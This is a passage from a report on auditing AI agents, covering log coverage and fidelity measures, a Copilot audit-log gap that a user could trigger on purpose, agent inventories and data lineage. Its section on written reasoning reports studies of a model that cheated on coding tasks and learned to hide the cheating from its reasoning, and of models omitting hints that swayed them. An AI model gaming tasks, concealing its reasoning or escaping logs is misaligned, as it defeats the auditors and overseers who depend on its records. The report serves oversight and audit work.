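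Besides the delegation and permission records described earlier, Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose "interaction records" for prompts, approvals and refusals, and "action records" made at the point where an action took effect. Their sample action record names the agent, the person it acts for, the service, the operation, the permissions in force and the interaction that led to the action. An auditor could learn from it that an agent created a calendar event for a certain user, but not what the event was, because the sample has no arguments or result. They describe the field names as placeholders and prefer to refer to tool outputs by hash.

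A hospital could follow any of these formats and still lack the data the patient database returned, which is the one thing the hospital needs.

### Coverage, fidelity and decidability

Nian and colleagues propose measures that make this kind of gap visible. As before, L is the audit record and R(s) is the set of recoverable fields about action s. Let S be the set of actions that matter for the audit, and let C be the actions in S for which the auditor can recover at least one field. Then:

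action coverage = |C| / |S|

Coverage counts an action even if the log contains almost nothing about it. Record fidelity measures how much the log contains. Let N(s) be the smallest set of fields that an auditor needs to reconstruct what action s did. For each action in C, take the share of N(s) that survives, then average:

record fidelity = (1/|C|) × Σ |N(s) ∩ R(s)| / |N(s)|, summed over the actions s in C

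Rule decidability is the share of rules that an auditor can settle from the record. If Π is the set of rules and ⊥ again means undecidable:

rule decidability = |{π in Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

The billing agent took 55 actions that night: 40 reads, 12 claim changes and 3 emails. Suppose the log contains all of them except 3 claim changes. Its coverage is 52/55, or 94.5%.

Now suppose each action needs five fields: the actor, the time, the tool, the arguments and the result. The entries for the claim changes and emails have all five, but those for the reads lack the result, which is the patient data. Each read scores 4/5, so fidelity is (40 × 0.8 + 12 × 1) / 52, or 84.6%.

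Under the hospital's disclosure rule, an agent that has read restricted information may not email an insurer until a filter has removed that information. The log shows that no filter ran, so whether the agent broke the rule depends on whether any read before an email returned restricted information. The auditor can see which records the agent opened but not which parts the database returned, and a restriction may cover just one treatment in a long record. The rule is therefore undecidable, even though coverage is 94.5%. If the hospital has three other rules and the auditor can settle all of them from the log, decidability is 75%.

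The hospital's audit might still be possible if the patient database keeps dated versions of each record, because someone can then work out what a read at 02:14 would have returned.

A deployer needs both coverage and fidelity, because either one alone can make a log look better than it is. If the hospital stopped logging reads, fidelity would rise to 100%, since the remaining 12 entries are complete, but coverage would fall to 12/55, or 21.8%. Fidelity also weights every field equally, so a log that lacks the time of each read would get the same score as one that lacks the patient data, though the two gaps would affect different rules.

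Suppose another rule requires approval for every claim change. One logged change without approval would prove a violation, but the log can't prove compliance even if all nine changes in it were approved, because the three missing changes may not have been.

The hospital also can't calculate coverage from this log alone, because a log with 52 entries doesn't show that there should have been 55. Someone has to count the actions in another source, such as the claims database, or give the agent a test task with a known number of actions.

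### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarize a company's documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include a field called AccessedResources, which lists each file Copilot used, along with details such as the file's name, location and sensitivity label.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was trying to generate Copilot audit log entries to test a product when he noticed that some were missing. According to his account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving a trace of that file in the log. He then found that a user could cause the gap on purpose with a small change to an ordinary request.

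Accounts differ on what the log contained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes access without any log entry, whereas heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the events' contents. The last two suggest that the log still recorded a conversation with Copilot but omitted the file. If so, the failure was one of fidelity, and coverage could still have looked perfect.

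Where the access was recorded probably made this worse. The log gets a file-access event when a person opens a file directly, but it is meant to get a Copilot event instead when Copilot opens the file for them. Pistachio's post defends this design because it would be odd to log the user as having opened the file directly. But when the Copilot event left out the file, there was apparently no ordinary file-access event to show that it had been opened.

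Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By July 10 Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as "reproducing". On August 2 Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on August 17 and he could publish from August 18.

Microsoft did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company answered that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On August 14 it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

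Customers did not have to do anything to install the fix, but they needed to know that part of their log was unreliable so that they would not rely on it in an investigation or a lawsuit. The fix improved future entries but, as far as the public accounts show, did not correct old ones. Pistachio warns that any organization that used Copilot before August 18 may have an incomplete log, including those that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA.

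The affected period may also be long, because Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online. Nobody has published a count of the affected entries. Korman inferred that most customers' logs were probably wrong from how easily he ran into the flaw by accident, and the AI Incident Database lists his post as the only report of the incident.

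An old log entry that names a file is still good evidence that Copilot opened it, but a file's absence from the log is very weak evidence that Copilot did not. Chat histories might fill some gaps, though Korman could not recover his own first example because Copilot had cut off the older part of the conversation.

A deployer can look for such gaps by performing known actions and checking whether the log records them. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers created an agent, performed a series of administrative actions, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. They found that four kinds of action left no entry between at least August 29 and September 25, 2025: changing an agent's login settings, changing the settings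 for its conversation log, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without either change appearing in the audit log.

Microsoft fixed the logging by October 5, and the researchers confirmed that all four events appeared. In November they found that two of the four had become unreliable again. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A hospital that tests its logs only when it buys a product would have missed this, so it should repeat the test after updates.

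### What it costs to check and record every call

Deployers may worry that recording every call in full will slow their agents down. Nian and colleagues offer some evidence on this from Aegis, a program they built that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision made.

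Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls had a delay of 23.1 milliseconds or less. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. It would add about half a second in total to the billing agent's 55 actions. These figures exclude the time a held call waits for a reviewer, which could be hours for an agent that works at night.

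The researchers also tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had selected, including attempts to use tools without authorization and to extract data. It stopped all 48. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, the hospital could expect about two false alarms every three nights. However, the harmless calls were simple ones such as database queries and file reads, and a hospital's emails about diagnoses might trigger more false alarms.

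Aegis stopped all 48 attacks, but even if they were a random sample of real ones, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. They were not a random sample, and attackers who know how Aegis works could try to get around it.

The main limitation for auditing is that these tests measured delay and blocking, but not how complete or accurate the records are in a working deployment. The records also identify the immediate caller but not everyone further up the delegation chain. I think the results are good evidence that full recording is fast enough, but weak evidence about how often the records would settle a dispute.

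### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can store this text if the provider supplies it. Some providers give customers only a summary.

An agent's written reasoning can indicate a possible purpose for its actions, which a log of the actions alone lacks. Suppose the billing agent opened the complaining patient's record and wrote, "The insurer rejected this claim because the diagnosis code is missing, so I need to look it up." That stated purpose helps an auditor apply the "minimum necessary" standard. If the agent wrote, "The restriction on this file has ended", when it had not, the auditor learns that the model saw the restriction but misread it. The actions alone would not show whether the model had seen it.

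Experimental evidence suggests that access to an agent's reasoning helps detect cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model monitoring it caught 95% of a set of systematic cheats when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

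An agent's recorded reasoning may leave out what drove its decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

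Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. When Baker and colleagues penalized their model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. An auditor therefore has reason to ask the provider whether training rewarded or penalized the content of the model's reasoning.

A more encouraging 2026 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, found that models were much worse at following instructions about how to write their reasoning than instructions about their final answers. This suggests that current models would struggle to disguise their reasoning on request, though it doesn't show that their written reasoning is complete.

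The auditor can treat the agent's reasoning somewhat like a witness statement and check it against other evidence. If the agent wrote that it had checked the patient's consent, there should be a tool call that did so. An incriminating passage is a good lead, but one that gives an innocent purpose is much weaker evidence, because the model may have written it without that purpose affecting what it did. The auditor also can't conclude that the patient's diagnosis didn't influence the agent just because the reasoning never mentions it.

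Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. An auditor could use the hash to authenticate a saved copy of the reasoning but could not recover the reasoning from it, which is a reason to keep the text itself.

### FINRA's guidance for financial firms

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, has published some of the more specific regulatory guidance on what to log. Its December 2025 annual oversight report was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes.

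FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that monitoring generative AI may include "storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people review outputs. For agents specifically, it suggests that firms consider how to monitor access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what an agent can do. It lists auditability as a risk because multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

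This is advice, and most of it is worded with "may" or "may wish to consider". *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a follow-up post by FINRA executive Ruppert, states that it creates no new requirements, though existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still apply. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* nevertheless describes strong logging as an emerging baseline expectation.

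US securities rules require brokerage firms to preserve business communications, but it is unclear whether AI prompts count. Diamond and Sheridan explain in *AI Prompts and Responses* that regulators have not settled whether a prompt is a software command or something closer to an internal memo. In *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, Saurack (2026) advises firms to treat AI interactions that involve customer information as records by default.

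That debate mostly concerns people who chat with an AI system. With an agent, the prompt and the final output may be a small part of what happened. If the billing agent worked for a brokerage firm, the firm could store Jones's one-line instruction and the agent's closing summary, and arguably have its prompt and output logs, without any record of the 40 reads. FINRA's separate suggestion to track agent actions would cover the reads, but the guidance does not specify which fields to keep, so a firm could log every read without keeping the data it returned.

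## Agents and channels that the records miss

A log covers only the systems that someone has connected to it. Suppose the billing agent's harness, the claims database and the mail server all keep excellent logs, but a billing clerk drafts appeals to insurers with a desktop AI assistant that nobody has connected to the hospital's logging. The auditor can then reconstruct everything the billing agent did and still miss how the diagnosis got out.

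Coverage depends on which actions the auditor decides to count, so measuring it won't reveal actions left out of both the count and the log. If the auditor counts only the billing agent's 55 actions and the log contains them all, coverage is 100%. If the clerk's assistant took another 45 unlogged actions on patient data that night, the true figure is 55%.

### What an inventory contains

An audit therefore also needs an inventory of the organization's agents. An entry might look like this:

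```
agent         claims-agent
owner         M. Jones, billing
purpose       correct rejected insurance claims
runs on       hospital server 14
credentials   claims database login; API key for the model
can reach     claims (read, write), patient records (read)
logs          harness log, database log
in use        2026-03-02 to present
last checked  2026-11-15
```

An API key is a credential that software uses to call a provider's service. The "can reach" line in an agent's entry should come from the permission settings, not the agent's purpose, since the two often differ. The dates matter because an audit concerns a particular night. If the hospital deletes the entry when it retires the agent, an auditor who looks a month later won't know to ask about the agent.

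### Testing an inventory against other lists

Organizations usually build an inventory of AI agents by asking each department what it uses. People forget tools, don't think of a meeting assistant as an agent, or would rather not mention a tool they never got approved, so the inventory is worth checking against lists kept for other purposes.

Suppose the hospital's inventory has 12 agents, all of them real. Staff compare it with three other lists:

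| List | Agents found | Missing from the inventory | What the list can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued credentials | 15 | 5 | agents that use a person's own login |
| Network traffic to AI services | 9 | 3, of which 2 were also on the credentials list | agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud |
| Invoices | 7 | 2, of which 1 was also on the credentials list | free accounts, and tools that staff pay for themselves |

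The three lists add 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 agents, assuming the last two are different agents. So the hospital has at least 19 agents, and its inventory, which lists 12, is at most 63% complete.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many agents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one list has n₁ agents, the other has n₂, and m agents are on both, the estimated total is:

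N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

The inventory has 12 agents, the credentials list has 15, and 10 are on both. The credentials list includes 10 of the 12 agents in the inventory. If it includes the same share of all agents, its 15 agents are 10/12 of the total, so the total is 18.

But the hospital has already found 19. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. An agent that went through IT approval probably got both an inventory entry and a login, while one that a clerk installed probably got neither. This makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate too low, so I'd treat the estimate as a minimum.

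Large organizations have struggled for years to inventory their AI. In March 2022, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had started to build an AI inventory but had no high-level plan covering all the requirements and milestones. It recommended such a plan so that Congress would get a complete and accurate inventory. Another GAO report that year listed the total as 685 AI projects as of April 2021. Without an independent list for comparison, that total gives little indication of how many projects are missing. Checking invoices would also be a weak test, because AI is often one component of a larger weapon or logistics program and may not have its own budget line.

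### Claude Cowork

An organization can also have an agent in its inventory and still get no usable records from it. This was true of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for much of 2026. Cowork can read and change files, browse the web and run scheduled tasks.

Anthropic released a preview of Cowork on January 12, according to its *Release notes*. By late March, Cowork was also available to companies on the Team and Enterprise plans, and it was on by default. The support page at that time, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a customer's reviewers use to retrieve records from Anthropic. Cowork stored conversations on employees' own computers, and administrators could not export them centrally. Anthropic told organizations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable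 Cowork for regulated work.

Some customers acted on this clear warning. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says the university kept the product off for everyone and calls the missing coverage its most critical concern. Customers who missed the warning and kept the default setting had an agent with no audit trail.

Cowork became generally available on April 9 with the gap still open. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* offered usage statistics and a stream of OpenTelemetry events, which could include tool calls, the files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person approved each action. But Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that Cowork sends no events until an administrator sets a destination for them. Current versions also omit prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. Anthropic says the stream doesn't replace audit logging.

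Anthropic announced coverage of Cowork in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, which it dates to August 11, seven months after Cowork's first preview and four months after its general availability. The coverage began as a beta for Enterprise customers and also included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring tools, says in its guide *Securing Claude Cowork* that the full release came on August 26 and that the separate audit log export still has no Cowork events. An auditor who requests only "the audit log" could therefore still find no record of Cowork activity.

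### What a customer has to switch on

The Compliance API doesn't record a customer's local sessions automatically. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* explains that in an Enterprise organization only the Primary Owner can turn it on. The API isn't available on Team plans, although Cowork is, so a small clinic on a Team plan would have to rely on OpenTelemetry.

Timing matters most for local sessions, which run on an employee's computer. Anthropic's servers capture each exchange with the model as it happens, but only while the customer has the API on. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* states that a session that ended before capture began does not appear in the list. If a session was already running when capture began, its record starts at the first captured exchange. Turning the API on later can't recover earlier exchanges, because they never went into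 the compliance record.

The same thing happens if someone turns the API off for a while. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that activity from such a period can't be recovered, though for organizations that use Anthropic's developer console, the feed records who changed the setting and when. An auditor there can at least date the gap. In a training course, Anthropic advises customers to turn recording on before any employee gets access.

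The employee's computer may still have the conversation, if the hospital can work out whose computer to search. Cowork sessions that run in the cloud are saved to the employee's account, and Anthropic's course doesn't list them among the records that depend on the switch.

### Which sessions are still missing

Even with the API on, Anthropic's documentation lists several exclusions:

- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console, or that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
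- Claude Code sessions in the cloud, including scheduled "routines"
- local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic keeps no data
- in organizations that have turned on Anthropic's HIPAA settings, local sessions from any product except Cowork and Claude Code

The last exclusion could matter a great deal to the hospital. Anthropic also makes an add-in for Outlook. If the hospital had the HIPAA settings and a clerk used the add-in to write to an insurer, the Compliance API would return no transcript of that session.

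The transcripts contain the user's requests, Claude's responses, and the tool calls and results, but not what happened on the computer. If Cowork ran a script that copied 40 files and printed "done", the auditor would see the script and the word "done". The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning and show images and PDFs only as placeholders. If the diagnosis was in a scanned letter, the auditor might learn that Claude received a document but not what was in it.

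An auditor can also miss sessions that Anthropic did record. Each cloud run of a scheduled Cowork task has an agent as its owner, though the entry also names the person who started it. The API's user filter for cloud sessions matches only the owner, so a search for Jones's sessions would leave out every cloud run of a task that Jones had scheduled. The API also has no list of scheduled tasks, and the entry for each run lacks the task's name, so the hospital has to keep its own inventory of scheduled tasks.

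A failed search is also ambiguous. If a reviewer asks for a particular local session and gets "not found", the session may never have existed, may have expired, may belong to an organization the reviewer can't access, or may fall under a no-retention agreement.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft compare

OpenAI added logs for Codex, its programming agent, on December 11, 2025, according to its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. The logs now also cover runs of "workspace agents" and their calls to outside services, according to categories listed by the security company Elastic.

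As with Claude Code, whether a Codex session is recorded can depend on how the user logs in. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, stated that the exports cover people who sign in through ChatGPT but exclude use with an API key. The June version omits that sentence without announcing a change, so a customer would have to test whether the exclusion still applies. Two employees running the same agent on identical computers could leave very different evidence, so the list of API keys is a good place to start an inventory check.

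Microsoft's audit coverage depends on who made the AI product. According to Microsoft, its own Copilots are logged automatically when a customer has auditing on, apart from faults such as the missing file references described earlier. AI applications from other companies appear only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft can detect some of them by monitoring the network or the browser, which may reveal tools that nobody registered. But a hospital that declines the extra charge could easily conclude from the lack of entries that no outside AI is in use.

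A product's "audit log" may not record what its AI agent does. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the coding tool's audit log records sign-ins and settings changes, but not prompts, agent responses or generated code. Customers who want those recorded have to set up their own logging.

### Fines for unrecorded messages in finance

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar gap in the records of human employees. To meet the record-keeping rules, many US firms archived their official email and chat systems. But their staff also did business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones, which the archives didn't cover.

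The first big case came in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted the failures and paid $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million*, 2021). The CFTC (2021), which regulates derivatives markets, ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million. In September 2022, the two agencies charged more than a dozen other firms, with penalties totaling over $1.8 billion.

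The SEC says it brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onward and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to an April 2026 release reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the combined SEC and CFTC total at nearly $3.6 billion since December 2021.

An archive of official email can be complete and still contain no WhatsApp messages, so investigators could not have found the gap by checking a firm's archive. They sampled individual employees' communications instead. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2023), in many firms nearly everyone sampled had made at least some use of unapproved channels. This shows how common the practice was, but not what share of business messages the firms had lost.

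In September 2024, the SEC charged 12 firms over missing messages, and 11 of them agreed to pay a total of $88.2 million. Qatalyst Partners paid nothing because it had reported its own failures and taken steps to comply, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024).

Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports critics' objection that firms paid tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in cases where nobody alleged direct harm to investors. It also reports the regulators' reply that the missing messages are often impossible to recover and that their loss can impede investigations. The SEC likewise said in August 2024 that missing records deprive it of evidence, in a statement quoted in Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications*.

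The reply seems right that missing records should be punishable in themselves. If regulators had to prove some other harm first, a firm that had kept incriminating messages would be worse off than one that had lost them. But a missing message isn't evidence of fraud, and this reasoning doesn't justify a penalty of $125 million.

The SEC has since sided largely with the critics. In an April 2026 release, it said that these cases, along with some about crypto firms and securities dealers, "identified no direct investor harm". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the release as also saying that they showed a misallocation of resources and "a bias for volume of cases brought". The SEC changed its enforcement priorities, but the release did not repeal the duty to keep records. A brokerage firm whose agent can send messages through an unarchived app would still have a gap in its records,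 though the SEC may now be less likely to fine it for the gap alone.

### The defense secretary's Signal messages

In March 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth discussed imminent airstrikes in Yemen with other senior officials over an unrecorded channel, the encrypted messaging app Signal on a personal phone. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that he had sent sensitive, nonpublic operational information. This broke department rules against using a personal device for official business and against sending such information through an unapproved app.

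The report also found that the department had not kept the messages as official records, although it was required to. The chat's settings had automatically deleted some of them, so the investigators received only a partial copy and relied on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*. The magazine had the messages because another official had added its editor to the group by mistake.

Federal law requires an official who sends a message from an unofficial account to copy it to an official account at the time or forward it there within 20 days. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for staff who use an AI tool that it doesn't log, but the rule would depend on people remembering to follow it. For an agent, a better option is to block every route out except those that pass through a gateway that records traffic.

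## Data lineage: what the agent relied on and what it changed

To judge whether the billing agent's actions were reasonable, an auditor needs both a complete list of them and the data the agent had when it acted. That data may have changed since then.

At 02:10, the agent looks up a patient's insurance and reads code 4417, which identifies an insurer. At 02:16, it emails that insurer about the patient's claim and includes the diagnosis. At 09:00, a clerk notices that the patient has changed insurers and corrects the code to 4471. A week later, an auditor opens the file and sees only 4471, so the agent appears to have sent the diagnosis to the wrong company for no reason.

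The agent emailed the wrong insurer because it followed the hospital's own file, which still had the old code. An auditor who misses this might recommend rewriting the agent's instructions, when the fault lies in how the hospital registers patients. But the agent may share the fault if it had also read a letter in the file about the patient's new insurance, since it then had reason to notice the conflict. The auditor therefore needs everything the agent had read by 02:16, in the form it had at that time.

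Data lineage, also called provenance, is the record of where a piece of data came from, what changed it and what was derived from it.

### Keeping what the agent read

A hospital can preserve the old insurance code in three main ways.

| Remedy | What the hospital keeps | What an auditor can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved content | a copy of each reply the agent received | what the agent received | a second store of patient data to protect |
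| Versioned tables | every past value of each row, with times | what the database held at 02:10 | nothing on documents or systems outside the database |
| Hash with a pointer | a fingerprint of the reply and the location of the source | whether a given copy matches the reply | no content if the source has changed |

Saving the content is the most direct remedy, and storage is cheap. If each of the 40 patient records is 200 kilobytes of text, the copies take up 8 megabytes a night, or about 3 gigabytes a year. The greater drawback is the risk to privacy, because the hospital would accumulate 14,600 extra copies of patient records a year, some with errors that staff have since corrected in the original.

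With a versioned table, the database keeps the old row when someone changes it:

```
insurer code   in database from     in database until
4417           2026-11-03 10:22     2026-12-01 09:00
4471           2026-12-01 09:00     (current)
```

The auditor can then ask for the value as of 02:10 on December 1 and get 4417. SQL, the standard language for databases, has included a way to write such queries since 2011. Keeping old values takes little storage when few rows change, because the database stores each old value once, however many times the agent reads it.

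To judge the agent, auditors need to search by the time the hospital recorded a value, not the date the value took effect. The clerk may enter 4471 with an effective date of October 1, when the patient's new insurance began. A search for the insurance in effect on December 1 then returns 4471, although the database did not contain that code until 09:00.

A versioned table also can't show what reached the agent. The agent may have requested only some columns, or read from a backup copy of the database that was a few minutes behind. An insurer's web page or a scanned letter that the agent read won't be in the table.

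A hash takes up a few dozen bytes, but if the pointer leads to the live patient file, the hash will show only that the file has changed since 02:10.

With versioned tables, the hospital can store a hash of each reply instead of a second copy of the data. The harness records the agent's exact query and a hash of the reply. Later, the auditor runs the same query against the 02:10 version of the table and hashes the result. If the hashes match, the auditor knows what the agent received. The reply has to be in exactly the same format, so a software update could make the hashes differ even when the data is the same. For anything outside its own databases, the hospital probably has to save the content.

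### The PROV model

Preserved data is more useful if the auditor can see how it connects to the agent's actions. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published a general model for this in 2013, called PROV. It has three basic classes:

- An entity is a thing such as a piece of data, for example one version of an insurance record.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as sending an email.
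- An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity. In PROV this can be a person or an organization as well as software, so the clerk is an agent too.

Named relations connect them, and each points from a result back toward its source:

| Relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity | an entity it took as input |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity | the activity that produced it |
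| wasDerivedFrom | an entity | an earlier entity that it came from |
| wasInformedBy | an activity | an earlier activity whose output it used |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity | the agent responsible for it |
| wasAttributedTo | an entity | the agent responsible for it |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an agent | the agent whose authority it used |

Here is the billing example as a small graph:

```
email 88c1
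  └─ wasGeneratedBy → sending the email, 02:16
       ├─ wasAssociatedWith → email-agent
       │    └─ actedOnBehalfOf → M. Jones
       └─ used → insurance record, version 1 (code 4417)
            └─ wasGeneratedBy → patient registration, Nov 3
                 └─ wasAssociatedWith → registration clerk

insurance record, version 2 (code 4471)
  ├─ wasDerivedFrom → insurance record, version 1
  └─ wasGeneratedBy → correction, 09:00
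       └─ wasAssociatedWith → billing clerk
```

The auditor traces the email to version 1 and then to the registration on November 3, where the wrong code entered the file. Nothing connects the email to version 2. The trace works only because the graph records each version as a separate entity. If the graph had a single entry called "insurance record", the auditor would follow the link to the current value and repeat the original mistake.

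### Recording lineage while an agent runs

The graph above omits the model, which read the insurance code and wrote the email. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV to cover this step. They add classes for AI agents, tool executions, calls to a model, prompts, responses and the model itself. With these additions, the middle of the billing graph might look like this:

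```
sending the email, 02:16 (tool execution)
  └─ wasInformedBy → model call, step 58
       ├─ used → prompt (included insurance record, version 1)
       └─ used → model (name, provider, settings)

response (included the text of the email)
  ├─ wasGeneratedBy → model call, step 58
  └─ wasAttributedTo → email-agent
```

Their software captures this information during the run. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code, and the software then saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response. If the programmer forgets to mark a tool, its work will be missing from the graph. The first version identifies each agent only by name and ID, although the design has room for version details.

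Souza and colleagues built the system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and an agent chooses among them with the help of a language model. Each choice feeds into the next, so an error could spread through thousands of layers. A researcher can use the graph to look up the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, trace bad data to its origin, and list the later steps it affected.

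The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. The evaluation used an imitation of the planned workflow because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. It shows that one graph can hold the answers to these questions, but it does not measure how often links in the graph are missing or wrong.

### Inferring lineage from ordinary logs

A hospital that has run an agent for months may have only ordinary logs, which list tool calls in chronological order. Neighboring entries can be unrelated, and an email may depend on a lookup 50 steps earlier. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs these dependencies afterward.

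The system first looks for exact matches. Let eⱼ be an output of tool call j, and let K(eⱼ) be the identifying strings found in it, such as a filename, a web address or a record number. Let refs(cᵢ.args) be the references in the arguments of call i. The system adds a link from the output eⱼ to the later call i if:

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ.args) ≠ ∅ and j < i

The system links a later call to an earlier output only if the call includes something that identifies that output. For example, if a lookup returns insurance record "cov-20931" and a later call requests "cov-20931", the system links them.

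Next it looks for weaker evidence, such as a value that appears in an earlier reply and again in a later call. It stores these matches only as candidates. Suppose the email's subject line contains the insurer code 4417, and nine of the 40 patients have that insurer. The code then matches nine lookups, and the match alone can't show which one the agent relied on. The method can also miss real dependencies. If the record contains a diagnosis code and the email contains the phrase "heart failure", the two share no text to match.

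Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it refers to items that exist, keeps events in chronological order and connects the right kinds of items. A proposed link can pass all these checks and still be false. But auditors can tell exact links, candidates and the language model's changes apart, so a cautious auditor can rely on the exact links and treat the others as leads.

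The system can also combine several runs into one graph and show which steps most of them share. Wu and colleagues designed this for developers, but an auditor could use it to check whether the agent did something on the night in question that it rarely does.

It is too early to rely on the reconstructed graphs as evidence. Wu and colleagues have marked the correct links by hand in 10 logs, for a total of 234 links. They call the first results promising but give no accuracy figures, and a full evaluation is underway. They have not assessed the method on very long logs or large collections of logs. Until someone publishes error rates, a hospital that can still choose should record lineage as the agent runs rather than reconstruct it afterward.

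### What the agent saw and what caused the action

A lineage graph can show that the insurance code was in the model's input when it wrote the email, but not that the code is why the agent chose that insurer. By the end of the night, the input may include material from all 40 patient records, and a graph built from it would connect the last email to every record.

In PROV, an activity can use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first, so whoever builds the graph has to assert a derivation separately. For ordinary software, they can often justify that assertion by reading the code. This doesn't work for a language model, and the model's own explanation may leave out what influenced its output.

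An experiment can provide better evidence. If the hospital saved the model's full input, the auditor can run the same model on it again, with the email tool disconnected so that no email is sent. The auditor then changes only the code, from 4417 to 4471, and runs the model again. Because a model's output varies, each version needs many runs. If the model picked the old insurer in 20 out of 20 runs with the original code, and the new insurer in 19 out of 20 with the corrected one, that would be strong evidence that the code determines which insurer the model writes to.

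The test can mislead when the same information appears twice. If an old letter in the file also names the previous insurer, the model may keep choosing that insurer after the auditor changes the code. The code alone might still have been enough to produce that choice, so the auditor should also try changing the letter, and then both together. The test requires the exact version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. It also shows how the model tends to behave with that input, which is slightly different from showing what happened at 02:16.

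For some rules, the distinction between what the agent saw and what it relied on doesn't matter. If the hospital forbids the email agent to read psychiatric notes, the auditor only has to show that it read one. But if a patient asks why the agent disclosed a diagnosis, the auditor can't answer with just a list of everything the agent saw.

### Finding everything that a wrong output affected

Auditors can also follow lineage forward to find out how far an error spread. The procedure is simple if the graph is complete:

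1. Start a list, D, that contains only the wrong item.
2. Find every activity that used anything in D.
3. Add everything those activities produced to D.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until D stops growing.

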